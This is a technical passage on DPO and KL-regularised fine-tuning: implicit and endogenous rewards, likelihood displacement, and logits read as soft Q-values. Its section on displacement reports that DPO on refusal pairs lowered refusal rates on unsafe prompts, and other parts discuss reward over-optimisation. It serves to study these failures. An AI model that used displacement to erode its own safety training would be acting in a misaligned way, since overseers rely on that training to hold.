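The damage from a reward error depends on the prior and on β. Suppose the reference model gives some nonsensical text a probability of one in a million, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 10 points above everything else. The optimal policy then writes the nonsense about 2% of the time at β = 1 and 99.8% of the time at β = 0.5. In this case, approximating the posterior more closely would make the policy worse, and stopping training early might prevent this.

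Errors in an automatic checker have a similar effect. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) presents a model of training with such a checker. Without a KL term, bad answers in this model can end up with all or none of the probability. With a KL term of any weight β > 0, their share settles between these extremes.

Korbak's thesis treats this as the main argument for staying close to the prior. Developers can never be certain that they have the right reward function, and human text contains a lot of information about what people want, much of which the reward model probably does not capture.

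### One best output or a distribution

Korbak and colleagues also posted their argument on an online forum, where some readers questioned whether collapse is a problem. One argued that a policy should often converge to a single output, because the best action given one's beliefs isn't random. If users want ten different samples, the reward should include diversity, and matching the distribution of web text is a poor substitute. On this view, the KL penalty is still useful in practice because it keeps the policy exploring and stops it from changing faster than the reward model can keep up.

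Another reader thought it very important that the tuned policy remain a conditional of the original model. If nobody can give reliable feedback on whether a complex answer is true, staying close to existing data limits the harm from bad feedback. It is also the principled choice for someone who wants a model that predicts the world well.

A third reader complained that the post failed to distinguish collapse onto a bad output from collapse onto the best one. Someone else said that a weather forecaster should spread probability over several outcomes, but a program that finds the shortest path through a maze should just return it. The paper had anticipated part of this, noting that a full distribution lets us measure the model's uncertainty and that the single most probable output is often of poor quality. However, the second point is about the most probable text, and the critics were defending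 the text with the highest reward.

The reply was that the disagreement comes down to whether one wants a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts. That seems right, although the two sides also differed over how far the reward can be trusted. The maze and weather examples can also be reconciled. A policy that always writes "70% chance of rain" has collapsed completely as a distribution over texts. It still gives a forecast, but we can no longer read any uncertainty from its token probabilities.

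### Tools and conversations

The forum discussion also raised the case of a model that queries a search engine or talks to a person. Its best policy then depends on the responses it receives, so finding the right distribution over texts is no longer enough. The authors replied that one can view such a policy as a separate distribution for each situation, and that each distribution may collapse onto its best action, which is arguably what one wants from an agent.

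*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri et al., 2026) keeps the Bayesian formula by applying it to whole trajectories and including the environment's responses in the prior. It samples from the posterior without training the agent's model. The agent makes 15 attempts in parallel, a smaller trained model predicts how well each will turn out, and the program drops weak attempts and copies promising ones. On WebShop, a simulated shopping task, GPT-5.1 scored 0.17 with one attempt, 0.52 by keeping the best of 15, and 0.54 with the new method. On TextCraft, a crafting game, the new method scored 0.79, lower than the 0.89 from keeping the best of 15.

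Hwang and colleagues treat this posterior as the optimum of KL-penalised training. The two are equal only if each action always gets the same response. Otherwise the posterior also makes lucky responses more likely than they really are, as with the unreliable tool in the last section. In a simulator this does little harm, since the program can throw away the attempts in which a tool failed. An agent that sends a real payment gets one attempt, and would take too many risks if it acted on that posterior.

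## The implicit reward in direct preference optimisation

Given the tuned probabilities, the reference probabilities and β, we can invert the formula for the optimal policy to find the reward for which the tuned policy would be optimal, up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used this in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) to train language models on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. DPO instead fits an implicit reward, which is β times the log of the ratio of tuned to reference probability. Because this reward depends on a ratio, a response can have a high implicit reward and still be very improbable.

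### From comparisons to a loss

With the prompt x written out, solving the last section's formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is the constant that makes the optimal probabilities sum to 1. Computing it exactly would mean summing over every possible response to the prompt, which isn't feasible. DPO avoids this sum by assuming a model of how raters choose between responses.

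The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, assumes that each response has a reward and that the chance of a rater preferring y₁ to y₂ depends on the gap between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

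Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x). When we substitute the expression for r and subtract, that term cancels:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))).

The last step replaces π* with the network in training, π_θ, and applies the log loss to the raters' actual choices. If a rater preferred y_w to y_l, the loss on that pair is

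−log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

DPO uses the same log loss as pretraining, but to predict which of two responses a rater will choose rather than the next token. If DPO calibrates any probability, it is this preference probability. The probability of a response enters the loss only through a ratio.

Each training step raises log π_θ(y_w|x) and lowers log π_θ(y_l|x), weighted by β times the probability that the model currently assigns to y_l being preferred to y_w. At the start, the tuned and reference models are the same, so every implicit reward is 0 and the weight is β/2. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin get almost no weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

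### What the comparisons identify

Adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt changes neither which response a rater would prefer nor the optimal policy. Comparisons therefore identify only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO loses no generality as a result, since any reward function can be written as β log(π/π_ref) after subtracting a constant for each prompt. That constant is β log Z(x), the soft value V of the prompt, so the implicit reward is r − V, the advantage of the whole response.

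This rules out comparing implicit rewards across prompts. Suppose that all responses to one prompt are equally excellent and all responses to another are equally dreadful. The optimal policy then matches the reference model on both prompts, and all the implicit rewards are 0.

The table gives two examples with β = 0.1. Responses A and B answer one prompt, and C and D answer another.

| Response | Reference probability | Tuned probability | Log of ratio | Implicit reward |
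|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.693 | 0.069 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.693 | −0.069 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.223 | −0.022 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.609 | 0.161 |

A's implicit reward is 0.139 higher than B's, so the implied probability that a rater prefers A is σ(0.139) = 0.535. Although the tuned policy writes A four times as often as B, the odds that a rater prefers A are only 4^0.1, or about 1.15 to 1. For the odds to reach 4 to 1, training would have to change the ratio of the two responses' probabilities by a factor of 4¹⁰, which is about a million. In a 200-token response, a 7% change in the probability of each token is enough to do this.

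In the second example, C is still eight times as probable as D after training, but D has the higher implicit reward, and the implied probability that a rater prefers D is 0.546. C's tuned probability is high because its reference probability was high. A tuned log-probability equals the reference log-probability plus 1/β times the implicit reward, so it is not itself a reward, and ranking responses by it can reverse the order of their rewards.

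The distinction matters because evaluators sometimes have the tuned model but not its reference. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a fallback that sets π_ref to 1 for every response. The score then depends only on the tuned probability, and C would score higher than D.

Even the correct ratio gives the raters' reward only if their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and training has fitted their preference probabilities. The second condition is a problem when a dataset contains only one verdict per pair. The loss on such a pair keeps falling however wide the gap in implicit reward grows, so the size of the gap depends on when training stops and on what the network learns from other pairs. The sign of a difference in implicit reward is therefore easier to interpret than its size.

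A model can also retain information about how common a claim is even when the claim has a low implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues note that developers may want a model to have learned about a misconception that half of all people believe, but not to assert it in half of its answers on the topic.

### The log-ratio as a reward model

If the implicit reward captures what raters prefer, it should predict their choices on new pairs. The natural comparison is with an explicit reward model, which converts the network's internal representation of the complete response into a single number. Developers can train both from the same network, on the same comparisons and with the same loss.

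*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 80 reward models, including chat models trained with DPO. Each test item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and a model gets the item right if it scores the better response higher. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. For DPO models, the score is the log-ratio. The table compares the top-ranked model, which is an explicit reward model, with two DPO models.

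| Model | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Older preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B (explicit) | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat (DPO) | 77.4 | 96.6 | 55.5 | 82.6 | 89.4 | 48.4 |
| Tülu 2 70B (DPO) | 76.1 | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 52.8 |

The DPO models did as well as the explicit model on easy chat comparisons but scored close to chance on the test sets of older preference datasets, where most of the leading explicit models scored between 71 and 75%. But the models differ in size, starting network and training data, so the gap may not come from the log-ratio. The absolute scores also overstate the models' ability, since models score about 20 points lower on average on the successor benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025).

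Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, removed these differences by training both kinds of reward model from the same networks (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B) on the same data. They repeated the training on three preference datasets and tested each model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets. On the held-out pairs the two kinds were about equal, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets the explicit model was ahead more than 90% of the time. The implicit model's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

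The implicit reward model's disadvantage is greater when developers use it to label new training data. Lin and colleagues had a Gemma 2B model generate new responses, ranked them with either the explicit or the implicit reward model, trained the Gemma model on the rankings and repeated the process. The model's win rate against GPT-4, as scored by an automated judge and corrected for length, rose from 5.9% to 10.1% after the first round of DPO. Two more rounds raised it to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and 11.1% with the implicit one.

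Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, show that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them. This rules out one suggested cause, that the model has a harder job because it must learn both. For a correct answer to lead every incorrect one by 1 point of implicit reward at β = 0.1, the total probability of correct answers needs to rise by no more than a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If that total starts at one in a trillion, it needs to reach no more than about one in 45 million.

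They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but generally hard to find. The log-ratios of a small model trained on pairs of valid and invalid routes ranked the valid route higher in 99.3% of new pairs, against 98.0% for an explicit reward model. Yet the same small model never produced a valid route when asked to generate one.

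Razin and colleagues instead argue that the log-ratio depends too much on exact wording. They trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four handwritten statements of agreement to four of disagreement, then tested them on paraphrases. The explicit models ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit models ranked about 2% correctly. This is far below chance, so the implicit models had learned to prefer paraphrased disagreement to paraphrased agreement.

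Training an explicit reward model on a pair raises the reward of any response whose internal representation is closer to the preferred response's than to the rejected one's. These representations tend to capture meaning, so the reward of paraphrases of the preferred response tends to rise too. For an implicit model, the effect also depends on which tokens the responses share. When "certainly" and "absolutely" are both likely in the same context, raising the probability of one can lower the other's. In a simplified case with one-token responses and fixed internal representations, Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit model's accuracy on unseen tokens stays at 50%. The softmax denominator cancels when we subtract one log-probability from the other, so training adjusts only the parameters of tokens in the training data.

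Their larger experiment used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and two training sets. UltraFeedback contains general chat comparisons, and RewardMATH contains mathematics.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy (%) | Implicit accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Same chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
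| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics set | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The fall to 51.5% on a second mathematics set fits the wording explanation well. The third row doesn't fit a general claim that implicit rewards are worse, because models trained on chat did about 10 points better on mathematics and code with the log-ratio. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. This finding also qualifies the results of Lin and colleagues, whose unfamiliar datasets contained chat, summaries and question answering but no dedicated mathematics or code sets.

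*RMGAP* (2026), a more recent benchmark of how reward models generalise across diverse preferences, still finds a large gap between implicit and explicit rewards. The log-ratio of Tülu 3 8B, a DPO model built on Llama 3.1, was correct on 55.4% of pairs. An explicit reward model also built on Llama 3.1 scored 64.7%, and the newer Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 70.0%. On picking the best of several responses, the three scored 31.1%, 42.1% and 49.2%. The models' training data differed here too, so the comparison is less clean than in the controlled experiments.

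This evidence suggests that log-ratios contain information about preferences, but a single log-ratio is a poor guide to how raters would judge a response's content. Comparing the log-ratios of several phrasings of the same answer would show how much the score depends on wording.

### Why preferred responses become less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of the responses that raters preferred. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. If the preferred response's probability falls from 0.02 to 0.01 and the rejected one's falls from 0.02 to 0.0025, the gap and the loss are the same as in the example with A and B. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to push the probabilities of both responses towards zero.

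Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that a fall is to be expected when developers first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses. The original DPO paper recommends doing so if no suitable fine-tuned model is available. Averaged over responses drawn from the reference model, the implicit reward is

average of β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = −β KL(π_ref ‖ π).

A KL divergence is never negative, so this average is 0 before training and below 0 as soon as the policy differs from the reference. If the reference model matches the distribution of preferred responses, those responses are typical draws from it, and their average implicit reward must fall because, as with log loss in pretraining, a model that already matches a distribution can only get worse at predicting it.

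In one experiment, a 2.8-billion-parameter model was trained to summarise Reddit posts. When it was fine-tuned on the preferred summaries before DPO, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected summaries fell during DPO, while the gap between them grew. Without that fine-tuning, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the rewards of preferred summaries stayed positive. The reference model and the other possible responses determine where zero lies, so a negative implicit reward for a preferred response doesn't mean that raters disliked it.

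We can't tell from the KL argument which responses gain the lost probability, and the argument can't fully explain the fall. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the fall likelihood displacement and also found it in models that had skipped the fine-tuning stage. In their simplest experiment, they trained a model on one prompt with a preferred and a rejected one-word answer. The table gives the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

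| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" and variants of "Yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |

The first case is harmless because the probability went to other ways of writing the same answer. In the other two cases, some of the probability went to answers with a different or opposite meaning.

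This happens because of how the network computes its logits. Each token has a vector, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with a hidden state that represents the context. Training on a pair moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels, and moving in the remaining direction may raise some third token's logit more than the preferred token's.

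In a toy example with two coordinates, the first represents how negative an answer is and the second how common it is as a one-word reply. "No" has the vector (2, 1), "Never" has (2, −1) and "Yes" has (−2, 2). With a hidden state of (1, 0.5), their probabilities are 0.72, 0.26 and 0.02. The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, 2), so training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state along the second coordinate only. Once the hidden state reaches (1, 4.5), "Never" has a probability near zero, but "No" has fallen to 0.38 and "Yes" has risen to 0.62. At β = 0.1, the implicit reward is now 0.34 for "Yes" and −0.06 for "No". "Yes" has the highest implicit reward of the three, although no rater compared it with another answer.

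For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the hidden states. The score is S_w · S_l − ‖S_w‖², where S_w and S_l are the sums of the hidden states over the preferred and rejected responses. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores, and ranking the sets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by size of fall. In the lowest-scoring sets, the preferred responses became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict the fall.

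The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO solely to make models refuse unsafe prompts. They generated two responses to each prompt, labelled refusals as better, and trained on the pairs. The models already refused often, so in more than 70% of pairs both responses were refusals, much like "No" and "Never". The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B. Razin and colleagues think displacement may often be benign in ordinary instruction following, where DPO has a good record.

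Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusals. It also raised refusal rates more than adding a loss term that directly rewards the probability of the preferred response. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) suggests that such ambiguous pairs may still contain useful local information, even if unsuitable for a loss based on the gap. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes another pattern, in which both responses become less likely while probability concentrates on outputs the model was already confident in. Two policies can therefore fit the same comparisons equally well but assign very different probabilities to responses the raters never saw.

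## Logits as token-level soft Q-values

DPO's implicit reward scores a whole response, but a language model generates one token at a time. If we treat each token as an action, the implicit reward splits into one term per token, and each term is that token's advantage. The same algebra applies to models that have only learned to imitate text, so it is less clear what the algebra shows about fine-tuned models.

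### The token-level decision process

Rafailov and colleagues work this out in *From r to Q*. As before, the state s is the text so far and the action a is the next token. The reward r(s, a) is usually 0 for every token except the end-of-text token.

Appending a given token to a given state always produces the same next state, and no state can recur because the text only gets longer. The possible responses therefore form a tree with the prompt at its root.

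Rafailov and colleagues include the reference model in their Q-value:

Q_ref(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + V(s′)

This is the usual Q(s, a) plus β log π_ref(a|s). The soft value V is the same either way, and the optimal policy becomes

π(a|s) = exp((Q_ref(s, a) − V(s)) / β).

This is a softmax with Q_ref/β as the logits. So we can multiply any network's logits by β and call the results Q_ref-values.

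They prove that, for a given β and reference model, each reward function has exactly one set of optimal Q-values and vice versa. Subtracting V(s′) and β log π_ref(a|s) from the Q-value gives the reward. If two different reward functions gave the same Q-values, there would be some token where their rewards differ but all later rewards agree, because every branch ends. V(s′) depends only on later rewards, so it would be the same for both, and their Q-values for that token would differ, which is a contradiction. The argument relies on the tree structure because, if states could recur, there might be no last token where the rewards differ.

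### The advantage of each token

With Q written out, the identity that relates a tuned log-probability to the advantage becomes

β log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The log-ratio of a token is its immediate reward plus the change in soft value V that it causes. When we add up the log-ratios over a response, the intermediate values of V cancel, and V is 0 at the end. The sum is therefore the total reward minus the soft value of the prompt, which is the implicit reward of the whole response.

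In the earlier example with tokens A and B, the reference model is uniform at each step, β is 1, and the soft value is 0.83 for the prompt, 0.62 after A and 1 after B.

| Text | Reward at the end | Log-ratio of first token | Log-ratio of completion | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, good completion | 1 | −0.21 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| A, bad completion | 0 | −0.21 | −0.62 | −0.83 |
| B, only completion | 1 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

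Each sum is the reward minus 0.83. Text B receives its reward at the end, but all the credit goes to its first token because nothing after B can change the outcome. We therefore can't tell from a token's log-ratio when the reward arrives. A rater who gave −0.21 for writing A and 0.38 for then completing it well would produce the same policy as one who rewarded only the finished text.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO loses no generality in this setting either, because one can rewrite any token-level reward function as log-ratios without changing the optimal policy or the predicted preferences.

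The raw logits in each state include an arbitrary constant. Adding 5 to both logits after token A changes no probabilities but raises V there by 5. The reward we calculate for each token that can follow A then rises by 5, and the reward for writing A falls by 5, so the total for each response is unchanged. The log loss and the DPO loss depend only on probabilities, so neither determines the constant. Raw logits can therefore be meaningfully compared only between tokens in the same state.

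Rafailov and colleagues suggest training on whole conversations and web-browsing sessions in the same way. In these settings, the terms in the sum no longer cancel completely. Before a search engine replies, the log-ratio reflects the average soft value over possible replies, but the next log-ratio starts from the soft value after the actual reply. The difference between these two values is due to chance, and the log-ratios don't include it, even if it affected which session the rater preferred.

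### Finding the false words in a summary

If DPO learns advantages, its log-ratios should be low at the tokens that make a response bad, even though raters judged only complete responses. Rafailov and colleagues tested this on the Reddit summarisation model from the last section, a DPO-trained version of the open model Pythia 2.8B. In one post, the writer has an offer of $38,000 for an entry-level job and asks whether to negotiate. The researchers took a correct summary and changed the offer to "250k" and the job to a "management position". The log-ratios were low at both false phrases and changed little elsewhere. They were low at the second error even though the first was already in the text. In two other examples, they were low at a made-up "busted knee" and an irrelevant "iPhone".

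These hand-picked examples don't give an error-detection rate, and Rafailov and colleagues call the result qualitative. The same pattern could also appear if DPO had only sharpened the reference model, making likely tokens likelier and unlikely tokens less likely. For instance, if π were proportional to π_ref², then at β = 1 each token's log-ratio would be log π_ref minus a constant for that state. "250k" would then score badly because the reference model gives it a low probability after "38k". Comparing the log-ratios with the reference model's log-probabilities would show how much preference training had added.

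### Searching for high-value text

The identity also implies that, at the optimum, the sum of β log π over the first few tokens of a response equals the rewards so far, plus β times the sum of the reference log-probabilities, plus the soft value of the text reached, minus the soft value of the prompt. The last term is the same for every candidate, so searching for the most probable partial response is equivalent to searching for the one with the highest total of rewards so far and soft value, after allowing for the KL penalty. This search doesn't need a separate value model.

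Beam search, which keeps the k most probable partial texts at each step and extends them all, is a simple way to do this. Rafailov and colleagues tried it on DPO models trained with three values of β, using 256 held-out Reddit posts and GPT-4 as the judge. Using five beams instead of one raised the models' win rate against the human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15%. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. Rafailov and colleagues read this as over-optimisation of a learned reward, in which a wider search finds more of the reward's errors.

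That reading fits, but beam search finds more probable text in any language model, tuned or not. Running the same search on the reference model would show how much of the gain came from the preferences. *AgentRM* (2025) compared explicit reward models, implicit reward models and a language model judge for guiding agents at test time, and the explicit models did best. This is a reason for caution about using implicit scores in harder searches.

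A small tuned model's log-ratios can also steer a large untuned model. Several methods add them to the large model's log-probabilities, which changes its behaviour without training it. Under the soft Q-value interpretation, these log-ratios estimate each token's advantage.

### Reading rewards from models that imitate

Nothing in the map from Q-values to rewards mentions preference training. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, apply it to models trained only to predict the next token. Their starting point is inverse reinforcement learning, which watches an expert act and infers the reward the expert was pursuing. With the temperature set to 1, one version of this method looks for the Q-values that maximise the average, over the expert's choices, of

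Q(s, a) − log Σ_a′ exp(Q(s, a′)).

This is the log of a softmax, so it is the same quantity that next-token training maximises, with Q written in place of the logit. A network that minimises the log loss has therefore also solved the inverse problem. Li, Xu and colleagues recover what they call the endogenous reward by subtracting V(s′) from each logit. Added up over a response, it equals

log π(response | prompt) + V(prompt).

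Of two responses to the same prompt, the one to which the model assigns the higher probability has the higher endogenous reward. According to the endogenous-reward paper, a response that occurs often in the training data gets a higher reward. On this reading, a popular misconception would also get a high reward.

To connect this reward with what people want, they must also assume that the expert's policy is soft-optimal for some unknown true reward. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this condition as near-optimal expert demonstrations. Let H be the response length and ε the largest gap between the model's and the expert's log-probabilities for any token in any context. Under the soft-optimality assumption, the first theorem bounds the difference between the preference probabilities implied by the endogenous reward and the true reward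 by Hε/2. For a response of 200 tokens, ε = 0.01 gives a bound of 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

A second theorem bounds how far a new policy trained to maximise the endogenous reward perfectly can fall short of the expert. This bound grows in proportion to Hε, whereas the bound for the imitating model grows with H²ε. These upper bounds don't prove that the new policy is better in any given case. Without an entropy bonus, the policy that maximises this reward always writes the most probable response, so the theorem in effect covers the collapsed policies of the earlier section. Li, Xu and colleagues add that a second round would bring no improvement, since the new policy is already optimal for its own reward.

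They tested the reward on RM-Bench, a set of paired responses on which guessing scores 50%. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the average is over three difficulty levels.

| Score used to rank responses | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
| Best trained reward model (Skywork, 8B) | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |
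| Same model as the first row, asked whether the answer is correct | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 64.6 |

The endogenous reward ties with the trained reward model on average, but it scores higher only on chat. It was computed from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned, so we can't tell from this result whether pretraining alone would have produced a comparable score.

The scores also depend heavily on the prompt. On a dataset of preferences from four professional fields, a system prompt for academics gave 76.9% accuracy on academic preferences, while a prompt for literature and art gave 32.0% on the same pairs. Li, Xu and colleagues count this as a strength, because users can specify what to reward. One would also expect this from a model that predicts what a certain kind of person would write.

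The training experiment did use a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was trained on its own endogenous reward. Its average score over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. The paper calls these results initial. In the one transcript it describes, the untrained model fails to solve the problem and then produces nonsense and Python code. Since every extra token can only lower a response's log-probability, the reward favours short and typical answers. That could help a rambling model even if the reward held no information about which answers were correct.

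### Log-probability or log-ratio?

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) similarly show in *Beyond Imitation* that supervised fine-tuning is equivalent to a form of inverse Q-learning, provided that later rewards aren't discounted and the reward isn't given extra regularisation. They also prove that errors in the recovered reward are at most proportional to errors in the policy, but this result assumes a strongly convex regulariser, so it doesn't cover the unregularised case in which the equivalence holds.

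Their experiments are more informative because they compare two ways of getting a reward from the same model. They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 demonstrations, saving a copy of each halfway through, and then continued with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. The reward for a token was its log-probability under the finished model minus that under the halfway copy. This has the same form as the DPO reward, with the halfway copy as the reference. The table shows the percentage of AlpacaEval comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the resulting model's responses to those of the original fine-tuned model.

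| Model | Log-ratio, token by token | Same total, paid at the end | Log-probability alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6 | 57.9 | 49.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.3 | 55.9 | 46.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.0 | 46.6 | 44.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7 | 65.6 | 50.6 |

On three benchmarks, the token-by-token log-ratio won 55 to 67% of comparisons, while the log-probability alone won 40 to 51%. The imitating model's log-probabilities are a valid reward in theory, but using them mostly made the model worse, which Li, Vu and colleagues attribute to the bias towards short answers. Keeping the V terms in the reward also lowered every win rate, by about 2 to 9 points. The researchers attribute this to noise in V, which is plausible because training does not determine the shift in each state.

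Giving the reward token by token also helped, most of all with Mistral. In theory, giving it as a single total would push the policy in the same direction on average, because rewards already given don't depend on the next token. The benefit therefore probably comes from less noisy training and doesn't show that the token rewards mean something different from the total.

They also changed a correct calculation in an overtime-pay problem to multiply by 2.2 instead of 1.2, and the log-ratio dropped at the wrong digit. Like the Reddit examples, this is a single illustration, but here the reference is a half-trained copy of the model and the training used no preferences. The log-ratio therefore measures what the model learned from the second half of the demonstrations, which includes correct arithmetic if the demonstrations are good.

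Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, accept that pretrained logits are soft Q-values but object that the resulting reward measures how likely a step is, not whether it follows logically. Their method samples 64 solutions per problem, keeps those whose final answer passes a check, and penalises the model for departing from the consensus among them. With Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 46.2% before training, 53.9% with the endogenous reward and 65.2% with the full method. The answer check uses information from outside the model, so the 11-point gain over the endogenous reward can't count as evidence about the model's logits. Some of the gains reported in the paper's text don't match its tables.

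Because of the softmax's normalisation, adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues had pointed this out before an appendix to *LC-ERD* mistakenly claimed that the softmax removes the ambiguity in the reward by forcing the probabilities to sum to 1.

### Every softmax policy is optimal for something

The main objection to reading logits as Q-values is that the theorem is too easy to satisfy, because it covers any policy that gives every token a positive probability. If the reward for each token is defined as β log π(a|s), with an entropy bonus and no reference model, then V is 0 in every state and the policy is optimal. The pretrained model gave "yes" a probability of 0.7 because "yes" appeared 70% of the time in the corpus. At β = 1, that model is optimal for rewards of −0.36 for "yes" and −1.20 for "no". A table of letter frequencies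 or a network with random weights is also optimal for rewards defined this way.

The theorem applies equally to tuned and base models, so it can't show that only the tuned model encodes desirability. The conclusions of the inverse reinforcement learning papers depend mainly on their assumption about expert writers, but a web corpus has many writers who want different things. If half of them always write X and half always write Y, a good imitator writes X half the time and Y half the time. That is optimal for an agent who is indifferent between X and Y, although none of the writers was indifferent.

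The stronger claim requires the recovered reward to do something it wasn't constructed to do, and to do it better than plain likelihood. It could predict preferences between new responses, guide a search to better text, or train a better policy. The evidence on prediction is mixed, since DPO log-ratios rank many unseen pairs correctly but depend heavily on wording. The beam search result still needs a comparison with the reference model. The strongest evidence so far is the training experiment by Li, Vu and colleagues, in which the log-ratio beat the log-probability on all four models. But the log-ratio compares two models, so the experiment gives little support to treating a single model's logits as values.

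Common text is often good text, so ranking responses by likelihood alone can do well on many of these tests. Popular misconceptions would make a better test because they are common but false. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one reference model on the same pairs of responses, with the raters' choices reversed for the second copy. If the two copies' log-ratios then ranked new responses in opposite orders, likelihood under the shared reference model couldn't explain it.

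## Why a policy does not split uniquely into credence and reward

The same tuned policy fits many combinations of beliefs and rewards. Dividing its probabilities by the reference model's gives one way to separate what the model believes from what training made it favour, but choosing between the combinations takes information that the policy's probabilities don't contain.

### Trading the prior against the reward

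For a single prompt, the optimum of KL-regularised training satisfies

log π(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β + constant,

where p is the prior. Suppose we know π and nothing else. We can pick any prior that gives every response some probability and set r(y) = β log(π(y)/p(y)). The policy π is then optimal for that prior and that reward.

If a model answers "Yes" with probability 0.9 and "No" with probability 0.1, its log-odds for "Yes" are ln 9 ≈ 2.20. Any split of this total between the prior and the reward gives the same policy. The stories in the table treat the prior as the model's credence.

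| Prior for "Yes" and "No" | Log-odds from the prior | Reward for "Yes" minus reward for "No" | Possible story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 2.20β | The model has no idea, and raters like "Yes" |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 2.20 | 0 | The model is 90% confident, and raters don't mind which it says |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 4.60 | −2.40β | The model is almost certain, and raters like "No" |

More samples would only measure the 0.9 more precisely, and new evidence wouldn't distinguish the rows either. Suppose we add a fact to the prompt that is three times as likely under "No" as under "Yes", and the rewards stay the same. A model that updates correctly subtracts ln 3 = 1.10 from its prior log-odds, so its probability of "Yes" falls to 0.75 in every row. A model can therefore update correctly on evidence while its output probability is far from its credence.

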